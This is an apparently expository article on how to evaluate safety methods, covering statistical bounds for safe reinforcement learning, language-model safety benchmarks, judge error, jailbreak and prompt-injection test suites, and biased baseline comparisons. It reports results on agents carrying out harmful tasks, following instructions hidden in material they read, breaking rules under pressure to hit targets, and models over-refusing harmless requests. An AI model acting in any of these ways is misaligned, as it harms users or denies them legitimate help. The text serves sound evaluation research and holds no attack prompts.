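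Dividing by episode length stops an agent from looking safe just because its episodes end early. But it also gives 17 unsafe steps in a row in a 20-step episode a higher score (0.85) than 760 in a row in a 1,000-step episode (0.76), so papers should report the number of unsafe steps as well as the ratio.

### What zero violations proves

Suppose that each test episode has the same chance p of a violation and that the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing none in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. If that chance is below 5%, the observed zero rules out p with 95% confidence. The highest value that survives is therefore the solution of

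(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 10,000 episodes, 0.05^(1/10,000) is 0.99970, so the bound is 0.03%. A good shortcut for large N is 3/N.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to test controllers whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. The bound also covers tests with some failures. A single violation in 10,000 episodes raises it from 0.03% to about 0.047%. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, a tester needs 45 episodes in a row without a failure. *CORE-RL* counts an episode as a failure if the agent exceeds the cost limit or misses its goal, so an agent cannot pass by ending every episode immediately.

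The bound requires independent episodes, each with a fresh starting state and fresh randomness. Safety papers often pool episodes from several trained policies, and the bound then applies to the average violation rate of those policies. If ten policies each complete 1,000 episodes without a violation, the bound on their average rate is 0.03%, based on all 10,000 episodes. The bound for any one policy, based on its own 1,000 episodes, is 0.3%.

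Someone who plans to train the method again wants to know how likely a new run is to produce an unsafe policy. For that question each training run is one trial, however long the test afterwards. Ten runs without an unsafe policy give

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 1 − 0.741 = 0.259

so the chance could be as high as 26%. "Unsafe" here means a policy that would show at least one violation in the same test. Testing each of the ten policies for a million episodes would define safety more strictly but would not lower the 26%. Bringing it down to 5% takes 59 training runs. To see why ten are so few, suppose that one run in five produces a dangerous policy. Ten runs would still all turn out safe about 11% of the time.

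### An example of fuller reporting

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report more in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* than most papers do. Their method, PS2-RL, passes every action through a layer that changes it, if necessary, so that a backup controller can still bring the machine to safety. They prove that this keeps the machine safe if the model of its motion is exact. In one test a simulated vehicle follows a winding path that leaves its lane, and in the other a drone flies a loop that rises above a ceiling. They trained each of eight methods with ten seeds and tested each seed's policy for 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 per method.

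They give the tracking error, the share of safe episodes overall and for the worst seed, and the largest violation in metres. Some of the vehicle results are below. MPS switches to a recovery controller when the planned action looks too risky.

| Method | Sideways tracking error | Safe episodes | Safe episodes, worst seed | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 0.53 m | 100% | 100% | 0 |
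| SAC with a high fixed penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.67 m |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 0% | 76.9 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 0% | 1.03 m |

CPO had more than twice SAC-Lagrangian's share of safe episodes, but at its worst it ended up 77 metres outside a lane that extends 1.8 metres either side of the centre. If a paper reported only one of these columns, the choice of column would determine which method looked safer. With its worst seed, each method produced a policy with no safe episodes.

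PS2-RL and the high penalty both had no violations, so the test gives both the same bound of 26% for a new run, but only PS2-RL also has a proof. On the drone task, PS2-RL again had no violations, while with the same high penalty the drone crossed the ceiling in about 0.1% of episodes, by at most 4 millimetres.

Yun and colleagues saved policies at intervals during training, used ten-episode tests to pick one per seed, and then ran 1,000 further episodes. Running further episodes is sound practice, but the perfect record describes the selected policies and not necessarily the last ones. Ten episodes are also too few to catch rare failures. Anyone who relies on the 26% bound has to repeat the selection as well as the training.

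The episodes also started only from states from which the backup controller could recover, so the figures provide little evidence about worse starting states. In the drone task, all ten policies flew from the same 1,000 starting states. A state that leads one policy to a violation may well do the same for the others, so the 10,000 episodes are not fully independent. Counting them as 1,000 trials is more cautious and raises the bound on the average violation rate from 0.03% to 0.3%.

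A report should also state whether any safety filter was running during the test. When Yun and colleagues switched off the protective layer of a trained drone policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in every one of 1,000 episodes.

### Violations in training and in use

When an agent trains on real machinery, every safety violation matters, including those caused by random exploratory actions, whereas after training in simulation only the trained policy's violations matter. Ray and colleagues therefore want the training measure to cover all of the agent's actual experience, not just separate test episodes. They expect more training to move into the real world because people and complex systems are hard to simulate. If a robot starts training in simulation and finishes on real hardware, the violations after the switch need to be counted separately.

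Suppose method A takes 250,000 unsafe steps in training and its final policy takes 5 per episode, while method B takes 100,000 in training and its final policy takes 15 per episode. If training is simulated, A is safer from the first day of use. If training happens on a real machine, A starts with 150,000 more unsafe steps than B and makes up 10 per episode, so it becomes the less harmful choice only after 15,000 episodes. A group that knows roughly how long its robot will be in service can work out whether to give more weight to violations during training or to those of the final policy.

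A safety guarantee for each policy does not limit the total harm in training. If every policy used in training has at most a 1% chance of failure per episode, the expected number of failures over 10,000 episodes can still be as high as 100. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) addresses this by lowering the permitted chance of failure as training goes on. The bound on total failures then grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training for four times as many steps only doubles the bound.

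*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes separate sets of measures for training and testing, because each shows details that the other misses. The table below follows that division. Filling it in requires a complete log and enough test episodes, but no extra training runs. For a robot trained entirely in simulation, the training column can go in an appendix.

| | During training | Trained policy |
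|---|---|---|
| Evidence | seeds, steps and episodes | seeds, test episodes per seed, how the policy was selected, any safety filter |
| Task performance | return over time | average return and spread between seeds |
| Average harm | cost rate and total unsafe steps | average cost per episode, beside the limit |
| Cost above the limit | average of max(0, C − d) | average of max(0, C − d) |
| Episodes over the limit | number and share | number and share, overall and for the worst seed |
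| Worst episodes | highest cost | highest cost and average of the worst 10% |
| Longest unsafe run | in steps | in steps |
| If there were no violations | number of episodes observed | 95% bounds for the tested policies and for a new training run |

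## Comparing safety methods for language models

Safety methods for language models include training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its prompts and answers. Researchers compare these methods by giving each version of a model the same prompts or tasks and counting the harmful answers or actions. The trade-off between safety and performance is the same as in safe RL, but no simulator returns a cost, so someone has to decide what counts as harm.

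### What takes the place of cost and return

The usual safety measure is a failure rate, the share of prompts or tasks on which the model does something harmful. When the prompts are jailbreaks, researchers call this the attack success rate. A test may produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge, score them according to written instructions.

For language models, usefulness takes the place of return as the measure of performance. A model that refuses every request has a failure rate of zero, like the robot that never leaves its safe starting spot. Researchers can measure the loss of usefulness as over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Method A answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 15% of harmless ones, while method B answers 4% and refuses 1%. Over 100,000 requests,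 A answers two harmful requests and B answers four, but A refuses about 15,000 harmless requests and B about 1,000. A table of failure rates alone would show A as twice as safe and omit the difference in over-refusal.

Some benchmarks combine the two measures. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, describes one called NESSiE that pairs its test cases. A model passes a pair only if it withholds forbidden information in one case and provides authorised information in the other. A model that always refuses therefore scores zero. A model that gets 90% on each half could score anywhere from 80% to 90% on the pairs, depending on how often its failures fall in the same pair.

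The judge adds a source of error that a simulator doesn't have. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, score the same answers from 16 small models to HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. By their published counts, GPT-4o judged 6.8% of the answers harmful and Llama judged 15.6% harmful. Llama labeled 261 answers harmful that GPT-4o labeled safe, and the reverse happened only twice. If a team scored its own method with GPT-4o and copied a rival's failure rate from a paper that used Llama, its method could appear to halve the rate of harmful answers even if it had no effect. The team should score every method's answers with the same judge.

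Many judges can label an answer safe, harmful or ambiguous, with the last used, for example, when a weak model replies with nonsense. The standard scoring gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for a harmful one. A model whose answers are all ambiguous gets 0.5, the same as a model that is safe half the time and harmful the other half. The first model would rank higher than the second if ambiguous answers counted as safe, and lower if they counted as harmful.

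In a study by Shaik and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled 55% of the HarmBench answers ambiguous. When the researchers tried several reasonable ways of counting these answers, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places. On a set of short, obviously unsafe prompts, where only 6% of answers were ambiguous, the gap averaged 0.75 places. The models they tested had at most 4 billion parameters, and ambiguous labels are much rarer for larger models.

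### How benchmarks become popular

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for every benchmark on jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination (invented facts) released between November 2022 and November 2024, and found 31. As a control group, they collected 382 papers on the same topics that did not introduce a benchmark. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, with a limit of four hours, and the better result counted.

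The code ran without changes for 12 of the 31 benchmarks, or 39%. Another nine worked after repairs, three didn't run at all, and seven had no code. Half of the 24 benchmarks with code worked as published. Chu and colleagues write that 61% need modification, but that figure includes the seven benchmarks with no code and the three that never ran.

Nobody keeps a record of which papers use which benchmark, so the study measured adoption by citations per day. This rate correlated at 0.71 with the h-index of a benchmark's most prominent author. The h-index measures how often other researchers cite a person's work. Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code. Standard measures of code quality were not significantly related to citations.

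These results fit the suspicion that researchers choose benchmarks by reputation and convenience, but they don't prove it. A citation may be a passing mention or a criticism, and prominent researchers may produce better benchmarks. The result for runnable code does not show that working code attracts more citations than broken code, because it compares benchmarks that have runnable code with benchmarks that have no accessible code. The finding on code quality is based on only 27 public repositories. With a sample that small, a correlation below about 0.38 would not be significant even before correcting for the number of tests, so a moderate preference for well-written code could have gone undetected.

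The repairs create a more direct problem for comparisons, because two papers that name the same benchmark may have run different programs. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's software library, and six of those had problems connected with an update that broke older code. One tester fixed the failures by rewriting the benchmark's calls to the library, while the other added compatibility code or altered the library itself. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the repairs changed any safety scores, so the size of any effect is unknown. A paper can show which program it ran by publishing its repaired code and the version of each library it used.

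### What a safety score counts

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that writes five insults in 100 answers gets the same score as one that gives five sets of usable instructions for a weapon. The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only known risks with prompts fixed in advance.

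A failure rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a rough correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They illustrate it with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and query shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below uses their formula.

| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Unrefused queries per million |
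|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

Yu and colleagues report about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from their inputs and reverse the order of the two categories. Their general point still holds after the correction. Raising the refusal rate by one percentage point would stop about 590 answers per million on sexual content but only five on self-harm. The improvement on sexual content isn't necessarily more valuable, since one answer that encourages self-harm may do more damage than many sexual ones. The formula also assumes that people's real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, and it counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful.

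Even benchmarks that report the same measure by name may count different things. Solanke's catalogue lists these among its examples:

| Name | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| Safety score | no leak of forbidden information; an equally weighted score for personalised safety; a weighted score for medical safety |
| Refusal rate | refusing harmful requests, which is good; refusing harmless ones, which is bad; declining to answer when uncertain |
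| Attack success rate | all successful attacks; successes after removing repeats of one strategy; successes graded by severity |

A refusal rate of 90% could describe a cautious model in one paper and a nearly useless model in another. Solanke's examples show that such clashes occur, but Solanke did not count how often they occur across the catalogue. A paper can avoid this confusion by giving the formula, the judge and the definition of a failure beside each result.

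### Agreement between agent-safety benchmarks

When a language model acts as an agent, using tools such as email or a web browser, it can cause harm through its actions as well as its answers. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested whether four benchmarks for agents rank models in the same order. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks to carry out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts the agent under pressure to reach a target by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules.

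They used 12 models, with 50 tasks per model on AgentHarm and InjecAgent, about 250 on AgentDojo and about 80 runs on ODCV-Bench. The table shows unsafe rates for four of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo.

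To measure agreement across all four benchmarks, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. The calculation ranks the models on each benchmark and adds up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. Without ties, the formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Random rankings give an average of 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. The result was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so the four benchmarks agreed slightly less than random rankings would on average.

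The study gives no sign that the benchmarks agree, but it can't show how strongly they disagree. One model had no AgentHarm result and was left out of the calculation. Ten of the other 11 scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could barely rank them. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 had unsafe rates between 4% and 20%, and with 50 tasks per model, their order is partly luck. GPT-5.4 also judged the AgentHarm results, including its own.

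The AgentDojo ranking seems more reliable, because the models ranked similarly across its four main simulated workplaces. The strongest correlation between any two benchmarks was negative. Models that did well on AgentDojo tended to do badly on ODCV-Bench (rank correlation −0.53), but this correlation was not significant after correction for the six pairs tested.

Some disagreement between benchmarks is expected, since refusing a harmful user and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills. A paper that uses only one benchmark should therefore name the danger it tested. Suppose a team trains an agent to refuse harmful tasks and halves its unsafe rate on AgentHarm. That result supports a claim about harmful requests from users, but it isn't evidence that the agent will also resist hidden instructions or pressure to hit a target. To support a claim that the method makes agents safer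 in general, a second benchmark with a different source of danger is more useful than another set of harmful requests. The team should choose both benchmarks before seeing results, for the same reason as with tasks in safe RL.

The team may also have to add its own test of usefulness. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that 24 measure only safety. Another 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one tests for over-refusal. ST-WebAgentBench, one of the three with a combined score, counts a web task as complete only if the agent also followed the rules. On average, agents' combined score was less than two thirds of their ordinary completion rate, so they broke a rule in more than a third of the tasks they finished.

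### The capability baseline

Suppose an older safety method scores 70% on a safety benchmark and a new one scores 80%. The older paper used an older model that scored 60% with no safety method, while the new paper used a newer model that scored 78% with none. The old method added ten points and the new one added two, but a table with only the final scores would rank the new method first. Such a table leaves out a capability baseline, which shows how safe a model would look because of its general ability alone.

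Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how much this could matter. They use the title word for presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put every test on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most (the first principal component). A model's value on this combination is its capability score.
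3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The single capability score captured about 71% of the variation in 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of ability. It had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, which scores answers to 80 conversational questions, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Researchers used both as measures of alignment with human preferences. The tests of ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these measures of alignment behaved much like further tests of ability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low and recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability.

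The 0.40 threshold is hard to apply with so few models. Even if all 26 contributed to the Chatbot Arena figure, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8, which includes the threshold. A high correlation also doesn't measure how many points of safety a given gain in ability brings. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

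To test whether a safety method works, researchers have to subtract the improvement that would have happened without it. This is not necessary when choosing which model to use, because if more capable models really do cause fewer accidents, users are safer whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that safety research should improve safety beyond what ordinary development would bring.

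Later tests suggest that the link between capability and safety varies a great deal. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores across 21 models. When the study added 19 more models, the correlation was −0.16 across all 40 and 0.07 among the new models alone. With 21 models, a 95% interval around −0.45 reaches almost to zero, so the first result may have been partly chance. The study also found that, after adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in safety ranks on one measure and over half on another. Comparisons therefore need to control for developer as well as capability, because a method tested on one developer's model may benefit from safety training that the model already had.

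Low ability can also make a model look safe. Li and colleagues point to tests in which hidden instructions partly diverted web agents in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often weren't competent enough to finish the harmful task. A safety method that makes a model less capable could lower its failure rate in the same way. Among the small models that Shaik and colleagues tested, less fluent and less coherent answers tended to be labelled ambiguous, and ambiguous answers get half marks for safety.

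The best capability baseline for a new method is the same model without it, as in Coalson and Hong's comparison of jailbreak defences. If the method involves further training, a second baseline should receive the same amount of training on ordinary data, since any extra training may change how a model answers. Researchers should also test each version's ordinary ability. Li and colleagues also recommend comparing safety at matched levels of usefulness. If the methods' strictness is adjustable, for example, researchers can set each method to refuse 5% of harmless requests and then compare failure rates.

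The strength of the test needs the same care. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues, citing earlier work by Nasr and colleagues, that a fixed test budget can hide how much effort it takes to make a model fail, and that weak tests can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared benchmarks, has published the first complete results from its jailbreak benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sets rules for several choices that researchers usually make for themselves.

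The first rule is a paired baseline. The benchmark has 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. Every model receives each prompt in plain form and again in altered forms that are meant to get past its safeguards. The main result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers to altered prompts

Across eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without pressure to 18.7% under pressure. Comparing the two rates distinguishes a model that is unsafe even without pressure from one whose safeguards fail under pressure.

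The judge follows a written standard and gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it therefore fails, although a judge that only looked for refusals might pass it.

Maple and colleagues also fixed the rules for choosing models. They took the most downloaded eligible models with public weights, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. They meant to exclude any model used to create the test prompts, but later found and disclosed that they had included one. They grade each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. For example, a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more is "Poor".

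The biggest open problem is the judge. In a check against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If m is the share of unsafe answers it misses and f is the share of safe answers it flags, then

measured unsafe rate = f + (1 − m − f) × true unsafe rate

With these error rates, even a perfectly safe model would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%. The average measured rate was only 18.7%, so the judge must have raised fewer false alarms on the benchmark's answers than on the human-labelled ones. Its accuracy on the benchmark's answers is therefore unknown. Nine people labelled the first 40 human-labelled answers and largely agreed on which were unsafe, but only one person labelled the other 819.

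Maple and colleagues expect the relative grades to cancel out some of the judge's error. Missed harm does cancel out, because it lowers every model's rate in proportion, but false alarms add a similar amount to every model's rate and push the ratios towards 1. Suppose the reference model is truly unsafe 2% of the time and another model 8%. The true ratio is 4, which is graded "Poor". If the judge misses 16.4% of unsafe answers and flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates are 11.5% and 15.9%, and the ratio falls to 1.4, which is graded "Good".

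Three of the five larger models had negative gaps: they gave fewer unsafe answers to the altered prompts than to the plain ones. The models may have recognised the alterations and refused, or failed to understand the prompts, or the judge may have misread their answers. The results don't show which of these happened. Small gaps are also uncertain because each model answered 264 plain prompts. At that sample size, an unsafe rate near 11% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points from sampling alone, and one model's published gap was 3.3 points.

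The benchmark covers single text prompts and leaves out agents, longer conversations and models whose weights are private. It also doesn't measure usefulness. Maple and colleagues say that readers should look at safety scores alongside capability scores, which the benchmark doesn't provide. They keep the altered prompts and the judge's settings secret so that developers can't train on them, but this means that outsiders need permission to check the benchmark.

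A team with a new safety method could still use the paired design. It would run the same model with and without the method, on plain and altered prompts, and add a set of harmless requests. The method's benefit under pressure is the difference between the two versions' unsafe rates on the altered prompts. The resilience gap alone would not reliably measure this benefit, because a method could also shrink the gap by making the model less safe on plain prompts.

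## Judging progress across many papers

Anyone who wants to know whether safety methods are improving has to read many comparisons together. Random errors tend to cancel out over many papers, but errors that favour the newest method accumulate, because each paper compares its method with earlier ones.

### How small advantages add up

Suppose that four papers introduce methods A, B, C and D, in that order. Every team uses the same task, and every method stays within the cost limit, so the teams compare returns. An old baseline earns 50 with the first settings anyone tried, and any method gains 5 points each time its developers double the number of tuning trials. With equal tuning, C earns 2 points more than the baseline, while A, B and D are no better than it. Each team tunes its own method twice as much as the previous team did, and runs the previous method with the settings published in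 that method's paper.

| Method | Tuning trials in its own paper | Published return | Return of the previous method in the same paper | Return if every method gets 16 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old baseline | 1 | 50 | – | 70 |
| A | 2 | 55 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 4 | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| C | 8 | 67 | 60 | 72 |
| D | 16 | 70 | 67 | 70 |

Published scores rise by 20 points over the four papers, but with equal tuning only C's 2-point gain remains. The published order is also wrong, since D beats C in print but loses to it with equal tuning. Every published number is accurate, and rerunning any team's code would reproduce its result, so checking the papers one at a time would not expose the problem.

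### The case of metric learning

The clearest documented case comes from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a program can, for example, find pictures like a given one. The contrastive loss, an early method from 2006, pulls pairs of images of the same class together and pushes other pairs apart. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers published a series of replacements, and reported accuracy rose steadily. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss.

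Much of the rise in accuracy did not come from the new methods. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, while the competing methods used the weaker GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50's first match was correct for 48.7% of images in a standard set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training. The code's developers wrote in it that this added 2 points on the bird photographs, but the paper did not mention the freezing. Most teams also chose their settings based on accuracy on the test images.

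The baseline numbers were too low as well. Some seem to go back to a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images. For a batch of 32 images, this version would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied the low numbers instead of running the old method properly.

Musgrave and colleagues then compared 14 methods using the same network. They gave each method 50 rounds of automated tuning on images kept separate from the test set, then trained it ten times with the best settings. The table shows how often the closest image was a correct match.

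| Images | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Progress of 0 to 4 points is far less than a doubling, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that retells the case, goes slightly too far in concluding that no real progress is visible. On the cars, the best newer method made about a fifth fewer errors than the contrastive loss, a gap far larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

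CosFace and ArcFace, the methods that led on cars and products, came from face recognition research. Metric learning papers had consistently left them out, although nothing about them is specific to faces. Researchers had compared their new methods with weak versions of old ones and omitted some of the strongest existing methods.

Equal conditions can also be unfair to a method. FastAP, from 2019, did worse than the contrastive loss on all three image datasets. But when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256 on the bird dataset, FastAP caught up with the other methods.

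### How common the problems are

Several surveys have counted how often papers leave out what a fair comparison needs. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, examined 121 papers on learning to predict from labelled examples, all from a leading machine learning conference in 2017. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Crimes*, had two readers check 50 papers on software defences for 22 possible flaws. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, classified 85 language-processing papers that mention a random seed.

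Two surveys cover reinforcement learning. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recorded the evaluation methods used in 75 papers on agents that learn to work together. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, with two reviewers per paper.

| Survey | Papers from | Baselines | Repeated runs and uncertainty | Change over time |
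|---|---|---|---|---|
| Király and colleagues | 2017 | 55% had a state-of-the-art baseline, 9% compared with guessing | 32% gave confidence intervals, 3% a formal comparison | one year only |
| van der Kouwe and colleagues | 2010 and 2015 | 24% lacked a proper baseline | 76% gave no sign of how much results varied | no clear change |
| Bethard | 2015–2021 | not studied | 28% used a single fixed seed | no clear improvement |
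| Gorsane and colleagues | 2016–2022 | not counted | a third gave no measure of uncertainty | more reporting of spread by 2021 |
| McFadden and colleagues | 2018–2025 | 23% didn't show that the gain came from learning | 58% showed no repeated runs | not studied |

The percentages are not comparable between rows because each survey set its own standard, and some of those standards are debatable. In the survey by Király and colleagues, 40 of the papers without a state-of-the-art baseline included a reasonable alternative, and the reviewers often disagreed about what counts as state of the art. Bethard found that 48 of 85 papers used seeds in a risky way, but half of those compared methods over several seeds, which is normally good practice. Bethard objects that a fair comparison should vary the other settings too. The remaining 24 papers relied on one fixed seed, which is a clearer failure.

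The security survey is mainly about how much a defence slows a computer down, and its "proper baseline" is usually the original system with no defence. Adding part of the defence to the baseline makes the slowdown look smaller. Only one of the 50 papers had none of the 22 flaws, and the average was five. Of the 42 papers that used standard test suites, 28 ran only part of a suite without a good reason, which is the closest parallel to choosing convenient tasks.

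Gorsane and colleagues show how the choice of tasks can change a comparison in reinforcement learning. They reanalysed public data on four methods for controlling teams of units in the video game StarCraft. Over all 14 maps, one of these methods, QMIX, was clearly better than another, VDN. On a typical selection of six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN learned faster.

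Safe RL appears to have no comparable survey, so nobody can say what share of its papers under-tune their baselines, or whether practice is improving. The cybersecurity survey is probably the nearest guide, but it attributes some of the problems to that field's lack of standard environments, whereas safe RL has several test suites. Individual safe RL papers can't replace a survey, because they are not a representative sample. A survey that merely counted seeds would also judge some comparisons too harshly. *SEVI* (2026), for example, trained a real robot to plug in a USB connector and gave each method only three runs of three hours. Its method caused 15 unsafe events per run (standard deviation 4), compared with 35 (standard deviation 3) for an older method, a gap large enough to be convincing even with three runs.

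### Baselines built by a language model

A strong baseline takes work that neither the researchers nor the reviewers may want to do. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested whether a language model could do it instead. They collected 36 prediction tasks from articles in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning method. Claude Opus 5 received the data for each task and wrote a program to make the predictions. The program had 30 minutes to run, without a graphics chip or any previously trained network. The researchers repeated this five times per task and scored the results as

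strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (deep learning method − trivial predictor)

Suppose a trivial predictor that always gives the most common answer is right 50% of the time, the deep learning method 90% and the automatic baseline 88%. The baseline then achieves 38 of the method's 40 percentage points of improvement over the trivial predictor, so its strength is 95%. The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published method.

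This doesn't show that a third of such methods are worthless. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with published scores without rerunning the original methods. The model could often read the score it had to match, and it may have seen some of the data in training. Not all the baselines were simple, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural network library. Still, a reviewer who knew that a half-hour program does as well would ask what the new method adds.

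The same idea could work in safe RL. A language model could tune PPO-Lagrangian in a paper's own simulator, with as many trials as the new method had, and a robot that never moves could serve as the trivial policy. The clip experiment by Tomilin and colleagues suggests how much this tuning might improve the baseline. If a motionless robot earns about zero on Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's strength relative to FOCOPS was 50% with the default clip and 161% with a lower clip, with cost still within the limit. A language model could also write the route planners that were missing from the maze and city experiments.

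Safety methods are harder to judge this way because the score has to count both return and cost, and every trial is a training run that may need many millions of steps. The model might also exploit a flaw in the simulator or settle on a seed that happened to pass, so someone else should run the final test with new seeds. Defences for chatbots are harder still because the test is not fixed, so a fair check would need equally determined attacks on the new defence and the automatic baseline. Ellington and colleagues studied only prediction from fixed data, so using this approach for safety methods is still a proposal.

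### Why weak comparisons persist

Tuning competing methods well takes computing time and makes a team's own improvement look smaller, so a team has little reason to do it if reviewers want to see new methods win. The surveys offer only indirect evidence about what reviewers want. van der Kouwe and colleagues report that, in informal discussions, conference reviewers often blame flaws in papers on pressure to publish and mention arbitrary targets, such as keeping a defence's slowdown under 5%. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate cheating and attribute most of the flaws to a lack of attention. Bethard thanked anonymous reviewers for improving the paper on seeds, but posted it online after concluding that their review system did not suit papers meant to start a discussion.

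None of these surveys measured how many null results go unpublished, but an example shows why that number matters. Suppose 100 teams each test a new idea, and ten of the ideas are real improvements. With few training runs, a test might detect half of the real improvements and give a false win for 5% of the other ideas. On average, the teams would then get five real wins and 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false ones. If the teams publish only their wins, nearly half of the published improvements will be false.

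Unequal computing power adds to the problem. In the four-paper example, a larger tuning budget was enough to put D ahead of C. Gorsane and colleagues recommend interpreting every result in light of the computing power used to produce it, and tuning all baselines with the same budget.

Reviewers also have less and less time for each paper. Submissions to NeurIPS, the conference that Király and colleagues surveyed, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to figures from Ellington and colleagues. Submissions to ICLR, another large conference, rose by two thirds in one year.

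### Whether later work corrects the record

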